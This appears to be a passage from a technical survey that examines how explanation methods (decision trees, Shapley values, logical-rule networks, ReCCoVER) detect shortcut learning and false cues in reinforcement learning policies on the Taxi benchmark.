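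Researchers can't use this version of Taxi to test whether the method would expose a cue that stands in for the destination, because the passenger's starting point and destination are the same in every episode. With varied destinations, the method could predict that the taxi will stop at the wrong landmark, and when, but it would not identify the feature responsible. Identifying it would require changing one feature at a time and comparing the predictions, as the researchers did with fuel. The predictor would also need data from states in which the cue and the destination differ. Its estimates start at zero, so in states it has never visited, it would predict that nothing happens.

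### Policies written as rules

The methods so far add an explanation to a policy that is hard to read. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) instead trains a neural network that can be converted into logical rules, so the policy serves as its own explanation. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a way of writing any logical condition as a list of alternatives, each a set of requirements. For example, a condition in this form could be "(at R and passenger waiting at R) or (at G and passenger waiting at G)".

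The network has a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and each node computes

$$\hat{y} = \tanh\Bigl(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Bigr), \qquad \beta = \delta\Bigl(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Bigr)$$

The weights w_i are learned, and δ determines whether the node behaves like "and" (δ = 1) or "or" (δ = −1). With two inputs, weights of 6 and δ = 1, β is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 and the node's output is close to 1. If one is false, the sum is −6 and the output is close to −1. With δ = −1, β is 6 and one true input is enough to bring the output close to 1. The output layer in the new model also turns the results into action probabilities that add up to 1.

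After training, the researchers remove connections that make almost no difference to the policy. They then round the remaining weights in the "and" layer to 6, 0 or −6, remove unnecessary connections again, and write the result as a program in ProbLog, a logic language in which rules can have probabilities.

#### Policies that never pick anyone up

Baugh and colleagues had more trouble with Taxi than with their other tasks. When its settings were badly chosen, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for neural networks, produced policies that never attempted a pickup or drop-off. The taxi drove around until it reached the 200-step limit, for a return of −200. The networks in the GPT-4o study learned the same behavior under a limit of 100 steps.

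The rewards explain why a learner settles on never attempting a pickup or drop-off. An agent that acts at random loses about 4 points per step, mostly through illegal pickups and drop-offs, or about 800 over a full episode. Giving up both actions can raise its return by 600 points. After that, nearly every change lowers the return. A pickup is legal on only one of the 25 squares, and an attempt anywhere else loses 9 points more than a move. Even a correct pickup earns nothing until the taxi drops the passenger off at the destination.

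Ruggeri and colleagues mostly removed this trap from their version by giving 10 points for a pickup and using an action mask to block illegal attempts.

#### The state as a single number

Baugh and colleagues could train ordinary networks on Taxi with careful tuning, but they found no settings that worked for their own model. They had to train it to copy the action probabilities of an ordinary network that had already learned the task. They blame the state number, which changes by 100 when the taxi moves one row and by 20 when it moves one column, although the situation has hardly changed.

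That explanation would fit a network that received the state number as a quantity, but theirs has 500 inputs, one for each state, and exactly one is true at any time. The size of the jump therefore can't matter, since state 103 is no closer to state 102 than to state 3. The more likely problem is that the inputs have nothing in common, so the network has to learn the same move separately for states 102 and 103, as an agent with a table does.

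Encoding each feature separately would take only 19 inputs: five for the row, five for the column, five for the passenger's location and four for the destination. A single "and" node could then represent "row 1, column 0, passenger at R" for all four destinations. With state numbers, the network has to learn that states 100, 101, 102 and 103 differ only in destination, and that 100 different numbers all mean the passenger is aboard.

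The encoding also makes the final rules hard to read. Each of the action rules that the researchers print for Taxi refers to more than 50 intermediate conditions, some of which list over a hundred state numbers. One of the shortest is true whenever the state is not 16, 97, 123, 136 or 479. Decoding these numbers gives the following:

| State | Taxi | Passenger | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | at R | aboard | R |
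| 97 | at G | aboard | G |
| 479 | at B | aboard | B |
| 123 | row 1, column 1 | waiting at R | B |
| 136 | row 1, column 1 | aboard | R |

In the first three states, the taxi should drop off its passenger. The corresponding state for Y is missing, and in the last two the taxi is still on its way to R. The condition is precise, but it doesn't match any idea a person would use to describe the task.

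By contrast, in a corridor task where the network could form its own features from what the agent saw, the policy consisted of a few short rules. The researchers edited these by hand to suit a changed goal, and the new policy worked without further training. The same model might produce readable rules for Taxi if it received the features separately, but the researchers did not report trying this.

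#### What the conversion breaks

Before conversion, the copied policies had an average return of 7.926 when they always took the most probable action, close to the best possible average of 7.93. After the researchers simplified the ten networks for conversion into rules, the networks failed to finish within 200 steps from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting states.

The average return barely reflects this. When the simplified networks sampled actions from their probabilities, they still averaged about 7.6, probably because an occasional random move lets a taxi escape from a loop. If they always took the most probable action, and each failure had a return of −200, the average would be about 5.6.

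Baugh and colleagues trace losses of this kind to the rounding step. In one corridor-task example, three connections with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 all became 6, so the two weaker connections counted as much as the strongest, and the network selected two actions at once. The rules a person reads therefore describe a slightly different policy from the one that performed so well. The rules are also slow to run. The researchers stopped one Taxi episode in ProbLog after 30 minutes, while the network completed 10,000 episodes in 50 seconds.

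If the inputs were separate features, rules could reveal a false cue more directly than any of the other methods, since the cue would appear in them by name. But the rules could also omit a cue that the network uses, because the researchers simplify the network by removing any connection whose loss barely changes the policy in the states they check. If the cue matches the destination in all of those states and the network uses both, the researchers could remove the connections from either one. The rules might then include only the destination, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the original policy did not use the cue. As with the decision tree, the researchers have to check states in which the cue and the destination differ.

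### Whether it helps that the right explanation is known

Researchers often choose Taxi because they know what the right explanation is. Anyone with the map can calculate the true gaps and show that the published Shapley values don't add up. Ruggeri and colleagues could measure their errors against exact probabilities, and Baugh and colleagues could try all 300 starts and count the failures. In a larger task, these faults might have gone unnoticed.

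People know in advance how a good policy should behave, but a trained policy may behave differently. If a policy follows a false cue and the explanation names the destination, the explanation looks right but is wrong about the policy. Checking explanations against common sense therefore can't distinguish an accurate method from one that only describes the task. A stricter test would apply the method to a policy with a known fault and check whether it finds the fault. In practice, this means changing the suspected cue while keeping the destination the same.

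The objection about scale is also strong, because all four methods rely on Taxi being small:

| Method | How it uses the small size of the task | Difficulty in a larger task |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | trains on the policy's action in every state | must choose a sample of states |
| Shapley values | trains a policy for each of the 16 sets of features | over a billion sets with 30 features |
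| Event timing | checks predictions against exact values | exact values are out of reach |
| Logical rules | checks every state when simplifying | must rely on the states it happens to see |

Some of these difficulties are more serious than others. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a sample of feature sets, and predicting the timing of events does not itself require exact values, though Ruggeri and colleagues have yet to test their method on continuous problems. Sampling states is more of a concern when researchers are looking for a wrong cue. Mishra and colleagues already had to sample states for a second task, in which an agent recommends HIV drugs, and they kept the 568 most important states that the agent had encountered. If a false cue matches the right one everywhere the agent has been, no sample of those states, however large, will contain one that distinguishes the two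 cues.

In Taxi, a researcher can add the missing states, so success there is only a minimum requirement for an explanation method. A method that gives wrong answers about Taxi's 500 states is unlikely to do better with millions. Correct answers in Taxi, however, may depend on having a complete list of states, which the method won't have in other environments.

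## What counts as a shortcut in Taxi

To test an explanation method on a policy with a known fault, researchers must define the fault. Suppose a taxi delivers every passenger correctly in training, but navigates using a feature that merely matches the destination. Image recognition researchers would call this a shortcut, while researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert, would call it causal confusion.

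### Shortcuts and causal confusion

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their simplest example, they trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same layout correctly. When the layout changed, it did no better than chance, because it had learned to classify by location instead of shape.

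Researchers usually test a network on new cases from the same source as its training data. This can show that the network has memorised its training cases, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because the misleading pattern is in the test cases too. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing on cases that differ systematically from the training data. They add that people decide which rule is intended, since an object's location fits the training pictures as well as its shape does. The intended rule is clearer in Taxi, because the taxi earns its 20 points only by delivering the passenger to the destination.

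*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion. A program learns to drive by copying a human driver, and its camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The rule "brake whenever the light is on" matches the driver's recorded actions almost perfectly. The rule fails on the road because the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it. The same program drives well if someone covers the dashboard during training.

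Extra information can therefore make a copied policy perform worse while improving its predictions on test data. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulation, in which one of two networks also received the car's recent path. That network predicted the expert's actions better, but it drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). In their own tests with the video game Pong, adding the previous action to the network's input improved its predictions on recordings it had not trained on but lowered its game score.

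A reinforcement learning agent has no expert to copy, but it can still learn to rely on the wrong feature. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a medical program that learns to send patients with arm pain to urgent care because arm pain often accompanies a heart attack. The program then also sends a patient with a minor arm injury there. Arm pain is still important when treating an injured arm, so the same feature can mislead an agent in one state and be necessary in another. Similarly, the agent in Taxi can ignore the destination before pickup but needs it afterwards.

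A shortcut is a rule that works well in training but badly elsewhere. Causal confusion occurs when an agent misidentifies the reason for an action. Both terms fit a taxi that follows a proxy for the destination, but several other faults produce similar behavior.

### Failures that are not shortcuts

A researcher can tell most of these cases apart by comparing trips where the suspected cue matches the destination with trips where it doesn't.

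| Policy | When the cue matches | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a shortcut | delivers the passenger | goes to the wrong landmark |
| Is weak | often fails | fails about as often |
| Ignores an irrelevant feature | delivers the passenger | delivers the passenger |
| Exploits a badly specified reward | high return without delivery | high return without delivery |

Failure on the mismatched trips is evidence of a shortcut only if the same policy succeeds on the matched ones, because a weak policy fails whether or not the cue is right. The networks that never attempted a pickup are an extreme case of a weak policy.

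Even then, the agent may never have visited the test states. If it stores its values in a table, the entries for those states keep their initial values, so its actions there are arbitrary. An agent with a shortcut instead applies a rule that worked in training. To show that the agent uses such a rule, the researcher has to find that the taxi consistently goes to the landmark that matches the cue.

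A policy can ignore a feature without being at fault. For example, a policy that ignores the destination before pickup will pass any test that changes the destination at that stage.

An agent with a badly specified reward may use all the right features and still do something the designer did not want. Geirhos and colleagues count this as a kind of shortcut. One of their examples is a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing.

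A small change could produce the same behavior in Taxi. Suppose a designer adds a 10-point reward for every pickup, and a drop-off at any wrong landmark costs 1 point and leaves the passenger there. The taxi can then gain 9 points every two steps by repeatedly dropping off and picking up its passenger. Over 200 steps it could collect up to 900 points, compared with 26 at most for a prompt delivery. Research on shortcuts in Taxi is clearer if it leaves such cases out, because they involve no false cue and the remedy is to change the reward.

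### The argument for using Taxi

The case for Taxi as a test of whether a method can detect a shortcut has three premises:

1. If a cue always matches the destination in training, a policy that follows the cue earns the same return as one that follows the destination.
2. Forcing the cue and the destination apart makes the two policies behave differently.
3. Anyone with the map can work out how a sound policy should behave when that happens.

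If all three hold, a researcher can train a policy to follow a false cue, apply a detection method and check the answer.

#### Why the return cannot reveal the cue

Let d be the destination, c the cue and x everything else in the state. If g is a good rule for driving to a given landmark, the two policies are

$$\pi_{\text{dest}}(x,d,c) = g(x,d), \qquad \pi_{\text{cue}}(x,d,c) = g(x,c)$$

The taxis choose the same action whenever c = d. If these two features match in every state that occurs, the taxis take the same route in every episode and earn the same return, so running more episodes of the same kind can't tell the taxis apart.

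In a footnote, Jong and Stone imagine duplicating a state variable that the agent always needs. Under their definition, each copy is irrelevant on its own, because the agent can use the other, but the two together are relevant. A cue that always matches the destination is such a duplicate, so a researcher who tested one feature at a time on matched trips would conclude that the agent needs neither the cue nor the destination.

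#### Forcing the features apart

An intervention sets one feature to a chosen value. If a researcher changes the destination from d to d′ and leaves the cue alone, the sound policy switches to g(x, d′), while the cue-follower continues with g(x, d). Similarly, De Haan and colleagues point out that switching the brake light on and off by hand while watching the expert would soon show that the light has no effect on when the expert brakes.

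The other feature has to stay fixed during the intervention. If the software recalculates the cue from the destination at every step, changing the destination also changes the cue, and the two still match. The researcher would have to set the cue directly, because forcing a value on an effect breaks its link with the cause.

Gymnasium already includes one suitable intervention, the fickle setting, in which some passengers change destination on the way. If the cue kept its original value, the two policies would behave differently on these trips. The setting should stay off during training because the agent may learn to ignore a cue that is often wrong.

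This approach finds only the cues that a researcher thinks to change. This is a minor limitation in Taxi, because the state has only four features and a researcher can change each in turn.

#### The right response at each stage

After pickup, a sound policy should respond to the destination alone:

| Policy | Change the destination, keep the cue | Change the cue, keep the destination |
|---|---|---|
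| Follows the destination | goes to the new destination | keeps to its route |
| Follows the cue | goes to the old destination | goes to the landmark that matches the cue |
| Uses both | uncertain | uncertain |

The outcome in the last row is a real possibility for a neural network, which may have learned to combine the two features. The features never conflicted in training, so when they do, the network could do anything from delivering the passenger correctly to driving back and forth.

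Before pickup, neither a sound policy nor a cue-follower needs to change its action when the destination changes, so tests at this stage cannot distinguish them. A taxi that headed for the new destination before picking up the passenger would have a different fault from cue-following.

Testing after pickup may also fail to give a clear answer if the researcher looks only at the next action. There are 25 squares and six pairs of destinations, which makes 150 cases. By a count on the map, the two destinations share a best action in 89 of them, so a sound policy could take the same action before and after the destination changes, just as a cue-follower would. In the other 61, the two destinations require different actions. The most useful squares are row 2, column 0 and row 2, column 3, where this is true of five of the six pairs.

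Letting the taxi complete the trip is safer, because the two policies eventually stop at different landmarks. All 100 combinations of square and destination can occur with a passenger aboard, so changing the destination then never takes the taxi outside the normal task. Before pickup, the researcher has to avoid setting the destination to the passenger's own landmark, a combination that never occurs in Gymnasium.

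### Ties between equally short routes

Before pickup, a sound policy can still choose different moves for different destinations when two moves are equally good. For each of the four landmarks where the passenger may be waiting, the taxi has two equally good moves on 10 of the 25 squares. A test that counted every such difference as an error could therefore raise false alarms in 40 of the 100 situations before pickup.

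All optimal policies choose an action with the highest value and differ only in how they break ties. Dietterich describes removing this ambiguity by breaking every tie in a fixed order, such as north before west, which leaves just one optimal policy. Tied actions stay tied when the destination changes before pickup, so a policy with exact values and a fixed order would never change its action in response.

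Trained agents rarely learn exact values. Jong and Stone give a four-state example in which the learned values let the agent act perfectly but differ slightly between actions that should tie. Someone relying on those values would wrongly conclude that the agent needs a variable it could ignore.

The solution is to measure what the change of action costs. The researcher takes the correct values Q* from the map and compares the agent's new action a′ with the best one:

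$$\text{loss} = \max_a Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a')$$

If the loss is zero, the agent has only switched between equally good moves. Under undiscounted rewards, a move in the wrong direction before pickup loses 1 or 2 points, so it is easy to tell apart from a harmless switch. A policy that uses the false cue only to break ties doesn't count as a shortcut, because using the cue this way doesn't lower its return.

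The objection would be much harder to answer in a task where nobody knows the correct values. A change of action there might reflect a tie, a small error or reliance on the wrong feature, and a researcher would have to run more trials to estimate the loss.

### A false cue made from restricted trips

Ordinary Taxi has no other feature that an agent could use in place of the destination. The Farama Foundation's version draws each start uniformly from the 300 possible starting states, so the taxi's square is unrelated to the passenger's destination. The passenger's landmark rules out one destination and leaves the other three equally likely.

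Geirhos and colleagues suggest checking how well a simple system can do without the intended features. Suppose a taxi cannot observe the destination, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same situation. Once it has a passenger, its route depends only on its position. At best, it can take passengers from three of the landmarks to the fourth, which is correct for 3 of the 12 possible trips. It would never make a correct delivery on the other nine, so its average return would be about −148.

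Restricting the training trips changes this. The following is a constructed example, worked out from the map and not taken from an experiment. Suppose every passenger in training travels either from R to Y or from G to B. Once the passenger is aboard, the taxi can ignore the destination and go by its own position:

```
+---------+
|v: | : :v|
|v: | : :v|
|v: : : :v|
|v| : | :v|
|D| : |D:<|
+---------+
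```

Here v means "drive south", < means "drive west" and D means "drop the passenger off". The trip from R takes four moves down the left-hand column. The trip from G takes four moves down the right-hand column and one west to B. No wall blocks either route, both are as short as possible, and they share no squares. The taxi still needs the passenger's location to make the pickup, but it never needs the destination. Its average return on the training trips is 9.9, the same as a perfect policy's.

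If the passenger is at R and bound for B, and the taxi starts on the square below R, a sound policy completes the episode in ten actions for a return of 11. The taxi that relies on position drives to Y and drops the passenger there. In the Rust port, this drop-off gives a reward of −1 and leaves the passenger at Y. If the taxi then picks the passenger up again, it immediately puts them back down and repeats this until the 200-step limit, for a return of −200. Its average return over all 300 ordinary starts would be about −165, because its rule works for only 2 of the 12 trips.

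The researcher would have to watch the trip for long enough to tell whether the taxi is heading for Y or B. Driving south is a best move towards both destinations from R and from the square below it. A taxi bound for B doesn't have to turn east until it reaches row 2.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, also use the fact that researchers can usually choose how an episode starts. Their algorithm uses these chosen starts to decide which features to hide from a program that copies an expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never hides a feature that influences the expert's actions. In the Taxi example, the new start breaks a match that the restricted starts created.

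#### Why other pairs of trips fail

Most pairs of trips would not produce this shortcut. For example, if the trips were R to G and Y to B, both routes would have to pass through row 2, column 1, because the walls block every other way from the left-hand landmarks to the right-hand ones. A policy that uses only the taxi's position would take the same route from that square on both trips, so it couldn't reach both G and B. That policy would fail in training, so the agent would have to use the destination.

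The same square rules out any other pair of trips that both cross the map. If one trip crosses and the other stays on one side, they share a landmark, and a position-only taxi would have to do two different things there unless both trips end there. Only four pairs with different destinations work, each with one trip between R and Y and the other between G and B, in either direction.

#### Whether an agent would learn it

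The example shows that a shortcut is available, but not that an agent would take it. An agent that learns from rewards explores, especially at first, so it will sometimes carry a passenger bound for B into the left-hand column, where the position rule fails. These detours encourage it to use the destination. Perfect trips contain no such detours, so a program that learns by copying them is more likely to learn the shortcut.

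Whether a shortcut is possible also depends on the type of learner. An agent with a table could fail on the new trip, but only because its entries for that trip are untrained. A neural network that receives the features separately can learn a shortcut because it can apply a rule to new combinations of features.

Position is also hard to test as a shortcut, because a sound policy needs it too. Moving the taxi to another square changes the right action, so the researcher learns more by changing the destination. An extra feature with no legitimate use, such as the passenger descriptor that Gajcin and Dusparic added, is easier to test because a sound policy should ignore it.

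### How a wrong cue affects the return

When the cue is not always right, the average return of a policy that follows it is

$$\bar{G} = pR + (1-p)F$$

Here p is the share of trips on which the cue matches the destination, R is the average return on those trips, and F is the average return on the rest. A perfect policy in Gymnasium averages 7.93, so R is about 8. A taxi that never delivers its passenger and loses 1 point on each of 200 steps has F = −200. With these values, the average return over all trips is 8 if the cue is always right, 5.92 if it is right on 99 per cent of trips, and −12.8 if it is right on 90 per cent. The average falls below zero once the cue is wrong on more than one trip in 26.

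A policy that follows the destination would average R throughout, so the advantage of using the destination is

$$R - \bar{G} = (1-p)(R-F)$$

With R = 8 and F = −200, the advantage is 208(1 − p). It is zero when p is 1, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the destination. If the cue is wrong on 1 per cent of training trips, the advantage is about 2 points per trip. A researcher who wants an agent to learn the shortcut therefore needs a cue that is almost always right in training.

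These figures depend heavily on the rule for dropping a passenger at the wrong landmark. If any drop-off ended the episode, F would be about −13 after a wrong one. CSuite deducts 10 points for a drop-off at the wrong landmark. If the passenger also stayed aboard and the taxi kept attempting the drop-off for 200 steps, F would be about −1,890.

| What follows a wrong drop-off | F | p = 1 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 |
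|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends, 1-point penalty | −13 | 8 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Taxi loses 1 point per step to the limit | −200 | 8 | 5.92 | −12.8 |
| Taxi repeats a 10-point penalty to the limit | −1,890 | 8 | −11 | −182 |

An average return of 5.9 could therefore mean that the cue fails on one trip in 100 or on one in 10, depending on the version of the task. It could also come from a weak policy that sometimes gets stuck for reasons unrelated to the cue. Reporting the return separately for matched and mismatched trips removes both ambiguities.

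Rare mismatches are also easy to miss. If the cue is wrong on 1 per cent of trips, a test of 100 random episodes has a 37 per cent chance of including no mismatches, and an agent that follows the cue would then look perfect. About 300 random episodes give a 95 per cent chance of at least one mismatch, whereas a researcher who sets the destination by hand can produce one on the first trip.

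## An experiment that detects a false cue

In 2022, Gajcin and Dusparic added a false cue to Taxi, trained a policy to follow it, and tested whether their method, ReCCoVER, could find the states where following it did harm. ReCCoVER flagged all four states in which the taxi is about to drop off its passenger, and no others. Gajcin and Dusparic call the work exploratory, and the result depends heavily on how they set up the test.

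### The passenger descriptor

In their version, the taxi observes the usual four features and a fifth called the passenger descriptor. This invented attribute strongly influences where the passenger wants to go. One could think of it as a type of passenger, such as a commuter who nearly always goes to B. A sound policy should ignore the descriptor in every state, because the taxi always observes the correct destination. Gajcin and Dusparic don't say how many values the descriptor has or how often it matches the destination.

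Changing the destination creates a mismatch with the descriptor, because the descriptor stays as it was. Changing the descriptor may not create one, because the descriptor influences the destination, which may change to match. This may be why the fault appeared only in altered environments where the researchers had changed the destination.

They randomised the destination feature during training to make sure that a policy followed the cue. The observed destination was therefore noise, and only the descriptor indicated where the passenger was going. They call the result the confused policy. It is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates action values with a neural network instead of a table.

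The taxi loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for a delivery. It also gains 10 for picking up the passenger, a reward that Dietterich's and Gymnasium's rules don't include. The pickup reward affects which states ReCCoVER examines.

### The 16 critical states

Gajcin and Dusparic argue that it can be costly to explain an agent's behaviour in every state, and that a wrong action is riskier in some states than in others. ReCCoVER therefore checks only critical states, which are local peaks in value:

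$$S_c = \{\, s \in S \mid V_{\pi}(s) > V_{\pi}(s') \;\; \forall s' \in T_s \,\}$$

T_s is the set of states that the agent can reach from s with one action. It has to exclude s because in every Taxi state at least one action changes nothing (an illegal pickup, for example), and a value can't be higher than itself.

ReCCoVER found 16 critical states for the confused policy. Gajcin and Dusparic describe them as states in which the taxi should pick up or drop off its passenger, but they don't say how many there are of each. The rules of the task suggest the split. A passenger can wait at any of four landmarks and be bound for any of the other three, which gives 12 pickup states. The taxi can also be at any of four destinations with its passenger aboard, which gives four drop-off states:

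$$4 \times 3 + 4 = 16$$

The match also suggests that each destination had only one descriptor value in the states they examined. Otherwise, the same situation would have appeared several times with different descriptors.

The 12 pickup states are critical only because of the 10-point reward. The table shows this for a passenger going from R to B, without discounting.

| Situation | Value without the pickup reward | Value with it |
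|---|---|---|
| Taxi just below R, passenger waiting | 11 | 22 |
| Taxi at R, passenger waiting | 12 | 23 |
| Taxi at R, passenger aboard | 13 | 13 |

Without the pickup reward, value rises until the delivery, because each correct step brings the 20 points closer. The state just before the pickup has a lower value than the state just after it, so it isn't a peak. With the reward, the state just before the pickup has a higher value than the state just after it, because the 10 points are still to come.

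If r is the net reward for a pickup and V′ is the value just after it, the pickup state is a peak when

$$r + \gamma V' > V', \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > (1-\gamma)V'$$

Gajcin and Dusparic used a discount factor of 0.99. With that discount factor, V′ never gets much above 15 on the standard map, so a net reward of 0.2 points would have been enough. In the ordinary task, r is −1, and only the four drop-off states would be critical.

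ReCCoVER therefore examines the states where the designer has placed rewards. A taxi that follows the descriptor may take a wrong turn long before it reaches a landmark, but the method would not examine the state where it turns.

### One network for four sets of features

A policy may fail in an altered state because it relies on a false cue, or because the change has made the task much harder or even impossible. ReCCoVER separates these explanations by comparing the policy with others trained without certain features. Every policy fails if the task has become impossible, but if one trained without the descriptor does well where the original fails, the original probably failed because it relied on the descriptor.

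Gajcin and Dusparic train all the comparison policies in a single network, a technique they adapted from de Haan and colleagues' work on imitation learning. They write each set of features as a row of ones and zeros, G, and give the network the input

$$[\, s \odot G \,;\; G \,]$$

The first half is the state with every hidden feature replaced by zero, and the second half is G. Zero can also be a real value, so the network needs G to tell a hidden row from row 0. At the start of each episode, the program draws a set at random and hides the other features until the episode ends. It then updates the network only with stored experience from episodes that used the same set.

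Five features have 32 possible subsets. Gajcin and Dusparic used four, each of which lets an agent learn at least part of the task.

| Features the policy sees | G | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 1 1 1 1 | the whole task |
| All but the descriptor | 1 1 0 1 1 | the whole task |
| All but the destination | 1 1 1 1 0 | the whole task, while the descriptor matches |
| Neither descriptor nor destination | 1 1 0 1 0 | fetching the passenger |

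### Changing one feature at a time

For each critical state, the program sets one feature to a new value and starts an episode from the resulting state. To limit the number of tests, it keeps only those that start in a state the policy has rarely visited. It measures the novelty of a state as

$$\mathcal{N}(s) = \begin{cases} 1/\sqrt{n(s)} & \text{if } n(s) \ge 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

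Here n(s) is the number of times state s occurs in a sample of the policy's behaviour, which in Taxi consisted of 920 transitions. A state counts as rarely visited if its novelty exceeds 0.9. Novelty is 1 for a state that occurs once and 0.71 for one that occurs twice, so a rarely visited state is one that occurs at most once in the sample.

On average, 8.81 altered environments per critical state passed this filter, for a total of 141. If the descriptor has four values, there are 18 ways to change one feature of a state, so about half passed.

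The filter is loose for a task of this size. Taxi has about 400 reachable states even without the descriptor, and many of them will appear once or not at all in a sample of 920 transitions. An ordinary state can therefore count as novel even when the descriptor matches the destination. Each of the four drop-off states allows three changes of destination, so at most 12 of the 141 tests can support the main finding.

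### What happens in three steps

The program runs the original policy and the four comparison policies from each altered state for k steps, with k = 3 in Taxi. It detects causal confusion if, for some set of features G′,

$$\mathcal{R}^k(A, \pi) \ll \mathcal{R}^k(A, \pi_G(G'))$$

Here A is the altered environment and 𝓡ᵏ is the return over k steps. Gajcin and Dusparic give no numerical threshold for "much less than". They assume that failure brings a large negative reward, so a bad result is easy to recognise.

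ReCCoVER flagged four states, one for each destination, in which the taxi has arrived and is about to drop off the passenger. When the researchers changed the destination, the confused policy performed poorly, while the policy trained without the descriptor did significantly better.

Suppose the taxi is at B with a passenger bound for B, and the researchers change the destination to Y. The confused policy still receives a descriptor associated with B, so it tries to drop the passenger off. A policy that uses the destination drives toward Y.

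But three steps are too few for any policy to deliver the passenger. On the standard map, even the two closest landmarks, R and Y, are four moves apart. The sound policy therefore loses 3 points, and the gap depends entirely on how much the confused policy loses by its mistake. Gajcin and Dusparic don't mention a penalty for a wrong drop-off when they describe Taxi's rewards. The table gives the three-step returns under three possible rules.

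| What follows a wrong drop-off | Confused policy | Sound policy | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point penalty, passenger stays aboard | −30 | −3 | yes |
| 1-point penalty, passenger gets out and can board again | 8 | −3 | no |
| 1-point penalty, episode ends | −1 | −3 | no |

Only the 10-point penalty fits the reported result, so the experiment's environment probably had something like it. Under the rule in the Rust port of Gymnasium's Taxi (the middle row), the confused policy would have come out ahead. It could drop the passenger at the wrong landmark, pick them up again for another 10 points, and repeat the drop-off. Anyone repeating the experiment with Gymnasium's Taxi would have to check this rule first.

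Because the window is so short, one can also infer little from a flag about the policy that did better. A taxi that drives into a wall three times loses 3 points too, so the policy that sees neither the descriptor nor the destination could have beaten the confused one simply by not attempting a drop-off. To find out whether a comparison policy solves the altered task, one would have to let it finish the trip.

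### Why ReCCoVER flagged no pickup states

Gajcin and Dusparic expected the fault to appear only where the destination matters. A taxi doesn't need the destination to pick up its passenger, so ignoring it doesn't harm what they call "immediate performance". The confused policy and all four comparison policies receive the taxi's position and the passenger's location, so they can earn the 10 points equally well.

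In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) found that pickup is also independent of the destination in ordinary Taxi. Their program starts from one state and changes its features in small steps, collecting connected states in which the policy takes the same action. For a nearly optimal DQN, with the taxi and the passenger at R and the destination at Y, it collected only three states, which differed only in the destination and covered all three possible destinations for a passenger waiting at R. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action.

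The length of the window also matters. From a pickup state, a taxi needs six to ten actions to complete the delivery. After three steps, the confused policy has picked up the passenger and driven two squares, perhaps in the wrong direction, but it has lost no more reward than a sound policy would have. If the program ran each policy for ten steps, it would also record the wrong drop-off and could flag the pickup state, even though the pickup was correct. A short window keeps the test focused on the decision in the critical state, but it misses mistakes that reduce the reward only later.

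Setting the destination to the landmark where the passenger is waiting should have exposed the confused policy at pickup, even within three steps. A sound policy can then earn 30 points by picking the passenger up and putting them straight back down, while the confused policy would earn 8 by picking them up and driving away. This start never occurs in Gymnasium, and the count of 12 pickup states suggests that it didn't occur in Gajcin and Dusparic's version either, so it should have passed the novelty filter. They don't mention excluding it. Perhaps the comparison policies also failed there because they had never trained on such a start.

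### The retrained policy

The flagged states all had a passenger aboard. Gajcin and Dusparic concluded that the policy should use different features after pickup, so they trained a new one. Before pickup, it could use every feature except the destination, like the confused policy, and after pickup it could use every feature except the descriptor. They enforced this by randomising the excluded feature at each stage. ReCCoVER flagged no critical states for the new policy.

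This result was expected, because a policy can't learn to rely on a descriptor that is random whenever it matters. The result is more useful as a check for false alarms, since ReCCoVER did not flag the new policy for using the descriptor before pickup, where doing so is harmless. The 12 pickup states, which were in the experiment only because of the added reward, provide the same kind of check for the confused policy.

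Gajcin and Dusparic report how many states ReCCoVER flagged but not how many passengers either policy delivered. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the fault reduced performance over whole trips, or how much of the lost performance retraining restored.

### How much the experiment establishes

The clearest limitation is that the researchers built the confusion in. They did so because they needed a policy with a known fault to verify that ReCCoVER flags reliance on a false cue. But because they randomised the destination, the agent had no real choice but to rely on the descriptor. The experiment therefore can't show that an agent that sees both a correct destination and a matching descriptor would come to rely on the descriptor, or that ReCCoVER would detect an agent that relied on it only partly. False cues can also arise without anyone planting them. According to *Bad Habits*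 (2023), agents may help to create spurious correlations through their own behaviour.

The experiment already included an agent with access to both features, the comparison policy that receives all five. Its returns in the altered drop-off states would have shown whether an agent learns this shortcut when it doesn't have to, but Gajcin and Dusparic report only that the policy without the descriptor did better than the confused one.

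The researchers also chose the four sets of features in advance. All four include the taxi's position and the passenger's location, so the experiment could identify only the descriptor or the destination as a false cue. This was reasonable because the researchers had planted the cue themselves. Someone who didn't know which feature to suspect might have to train on all 32 subsets, and each added feature doubles that number.

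A longer list of subsets would not help ReCCoVER detect a shortcut based on a cue that the agent also needs. For example, the taxi that trained only on trips from R to Y and from G to B learned to steer by its position. ReCCoVER can't compare this policy with one that doesn't use the taxi's position, because no such policy could do the task. It could compare it with a policy that sees both position and destination, but that policy might have learned the same shortcut if it had trained on the same trips.

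Gajcin and Dusparic also checked the critical states by hand and worked out for themselves, from the flagged cases, which part of the task needed different features. In Taxi, that part is easy to identify as everything after pickup. It would be harder to identify in a task without such a clear division, and two people might divide the task differently.

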